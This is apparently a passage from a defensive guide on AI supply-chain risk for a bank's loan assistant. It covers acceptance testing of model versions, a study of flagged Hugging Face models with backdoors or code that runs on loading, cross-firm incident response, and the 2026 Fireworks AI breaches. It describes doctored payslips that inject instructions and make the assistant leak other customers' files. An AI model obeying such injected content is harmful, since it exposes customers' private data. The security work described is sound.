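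Before it starts, the bank should decide how many tests to add. If it kept adding payslips and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 5%, it would too often find a difference between two equally safe models.

Until the answer is clear, the bank should stay on the old model if its contract allows. The 5% level is a research convention that isn't based on how serious a mistake would be. A few more weeks with the old model usually do little harm, whereas a worse model could expose customers' data. The exception is a new version that fixes a serious known flaw.

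If the old model is no longer available, the bank can use the new one with tighter limits. It could switch off the email tool, have officers check the income on every payslip, and restrict repeat applications. If it can't do these things, it should go back to assessing applications by hand until the second round of tests is complete.

The bank should also read the nine failures. A failure that opened another customer's file matters more than several that made a summary slightly too flattering. If all nine used nearly the same wording, they may all reflect a single weakness. In that case, the coin-toss calculation would overstate the evidence, and the supplier might be able to filter that wording.

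Setting a limit in advance is often easier than proving that one version is worse. Suppose the bank will accept a model only if it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After 1,000 tests, the highest plausible rate is about 0.6% for the old model and 1.6% for the new one. Only the old model passes, so the bank can refuse the change for now without settling which model is better. If the new model failed 18 of 2,000 tests, its highest plausible rate would still be about 1.3%.

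Some of the tests should be new, because any attacks the bank developed against the old model concentrate on that model's weak points and may miss those of its replacement.

### How flawed models spread

The supplier may also use small models it downloaded itself, for example to sort scanned documents. If someone later finds that such a model is dangerous, the warning has to reach the supplier. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines where flawed models end up.

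They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by January 2026 in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. Some of the model files can run an attacker's code as soon as a program loads them. Others have a backdoor built into the model's structure, or contain unsafe operations that run when somebody uses the model. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names. They also used Hugging Face's records of which model each fine-tuned version came from, and looked for the names in applications hosted on the site.

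| Where flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| As the basis for fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model that classifies text as positive or negative had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those had moved to a safer file format, and the scanners had not checked most of the 24. Across the study, 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models had warnings of their own. The others may be safe, or the scanners may not have checked them.

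The researchers then traced what programs did with flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. They found no recurring pattern in which the program checked a model's hash or origin. For the software tools they examined most closely, they identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw. The conditions for the flaw were present in 553 of them. Some loading tools had no suitable safeguard, while in other cases the programmer had left the safeguard out or switched it off.

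These figures measure possible exposure, not attacks. A program can name a model without ever running it, and the model mentioned most often was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The scanner's labels may also be wrong. On the other hand, the study couldn't count private code, and most banks' suppliers keep their code private.

The spread happens because the warning stays on the model's own page, and a programmer who copied the model's name into a program last year has no reason to visit that page again. For ordinary software, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert a project when one of its components has a known vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing equally mature for models. They recommend vulnerability records that software can read, and a warning when a program tries to download a flagged model.

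Until such tools exist, the supplier should add each downloaded model's hash and parent model to its component inventory, and regularly check the inventory against published warnings. The check should cover parent models as well as the models in use, because a warning may have been published only for the parent. The bank can ask for the date of the last check.

### Handling an incident across four firms

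The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) divides the response to an AI incident into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, recovery, and a review afterwards. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline, engineers investigate, and the legal team is accountable for what the organisation tells outsiders. These roles are all within one organisation, so if a doctored payslip makes the loan assistant leak records, four firms may each appoint their own commander.

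The bank should lead, because it knows which customers are affected and can stop lending through the assistant. The others keep the tasks that only they can do:

| Firm | What it can detect | How it can contain the damage | Logs it holds | Whom it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Another customer's data in a summary, or unusual searches of its records | Close the assistant's account and assess loans by hand | Access to its database, officers' decisions | Supplier, supervisors, affected customers |
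| Application supplier | The same fault at several lenders | Switch off the lookup tool, or restore an earlier version | Prompts, tool requests, filter results | Bank, other lenders, host, developer |
| Host | Stolen access keys, unusual traffic | Cancel keys, isolate accounts | Which account called which model, and when | Supplier, and developer if the model is involved |
| Developer | The same attack against many clients | Add a filter, or restore an earlier model | Model changes and its own safety alerts | Hosts, firms that build on the model, authorities where the law requires it |

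The bank should be able to take the first step in responding to an incident on its own. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example in which an incident commander halts an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation. A bank that has to telephone its supplier first is unlikely to be that fast. However, the bank can immediately close the assistant's account in its own database without waiting for the supplier.

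Next, each firm should save its logs before restoring an earlier version or deleting anything. The host may erase its logs after 30 days, so the supplier should ask on the first day for the host to keep them. The logs are much more useful if each request keeps a single reference number as it passes through all four firms. Otherwise investigators have to match the bank's record of an opened file with one of thousands of model calls made in the same minute. For agents, CoSAI wants the logs to include each tool request, each time a person overrode the agent, and each attempt to exceed the agent's limits.

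The supplier should warn the other lenders it serves as soon as it suspects that the flaw affects them too. It can send the attack itself to the developer in confidence, after removing applicants' data. Official guidance on such incidents is still developing. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to work with CAISI to update incident response practices for attacks on AI.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

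Fireworks AI, a host with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The attackers reportedly took account information, billing information and "secrets", such as the keys that let one program connect to another (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

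The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud company where Fireworks kept its development machines. A day later, the attackers went through that company to reach the machines and then more customer data. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks detected suspicious activity the same day. The weakness was now three companies away from a client's own customers, beyond both the client and Fireworks.

Security engineer Marc David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) compares the accounts of three well-known clients that traced their own incidents to Fireworks. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts never went off. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia.

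Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records from its coding agents. The records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and the attackers used them to publish a tampered software extension. At the workplace software company Notion, the attackers obtained conversations with its AI assistant. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that less than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone.

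| Weakness | Who could have found it beforehand | How |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could misuse Fireworks' internal credentials to reach clients' secrets | Fireworks or its auditor | Test what a stolen credential can open |
| Development machines at another company gave a route to customer data | Fireworks | Trace which machines can reach that data |
| Uber's alerts missed misuse of a valid account | Uber | Imitate a thief using the vendor's account |
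| Cursor's records contained working credentials | Cursor | Search the records before giving a vendor access |
| Notion's conversations were within the attackers' reach | Notion | Check whether the vendor needs the full text |

Fireworks was best placed to prevent the break-ins, since its clients couldn't inspect its credentials or development machines. But each client could have found the weakness in its own systems that made the break-in more damaging. Testing the models with hostile prompts would not have revealed any of this. David recommends limiting what each vendor's key can access and from which networks, sending vendors as little data as possible, and practising how to cut a vendor off.

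Notion's experience also shows how slowly facts can arrive. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks tells partners about the breach, which at first seems to involve only invented test data |
| 3 November, morning | Notion cuts its connection and deletes its files from Fireworks' systems |
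| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the attackers may have taken real customer records |
| 8 November | The list of exposed data is confirmed |
| 9 November | Notion begins to notify affected customers |

Notion was right to cut the connection before it knew whether real data was involved, because waiting for confirmation would have taken another five days. A client that deletes its files in this situation should first save a secure copy so that it can work out what the attackers could have read. It must also replace any exposed keys at the services that issued them, since deleting a file doesn't disable the keys in it.

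Clients sometimes have their own evidence of an incident. After attackers broke into an account at the AI company Braintrust, SecurityWeek reported that three customers had seen suspicious spikes in their use of AI services. A client that watches for unexpected increases in usage may therefore detect a stolen key before it knows how the key was stolen.

The bank can rehearse a breach like this in an afternoon. In the test copy, its security staff use the supplier's account from an unfamiliar network, open several hundred files on invented customers, and see whether an alert goes off. Then they close the account, replace its keys, and measure how long it takes before officers can process applications by hand.
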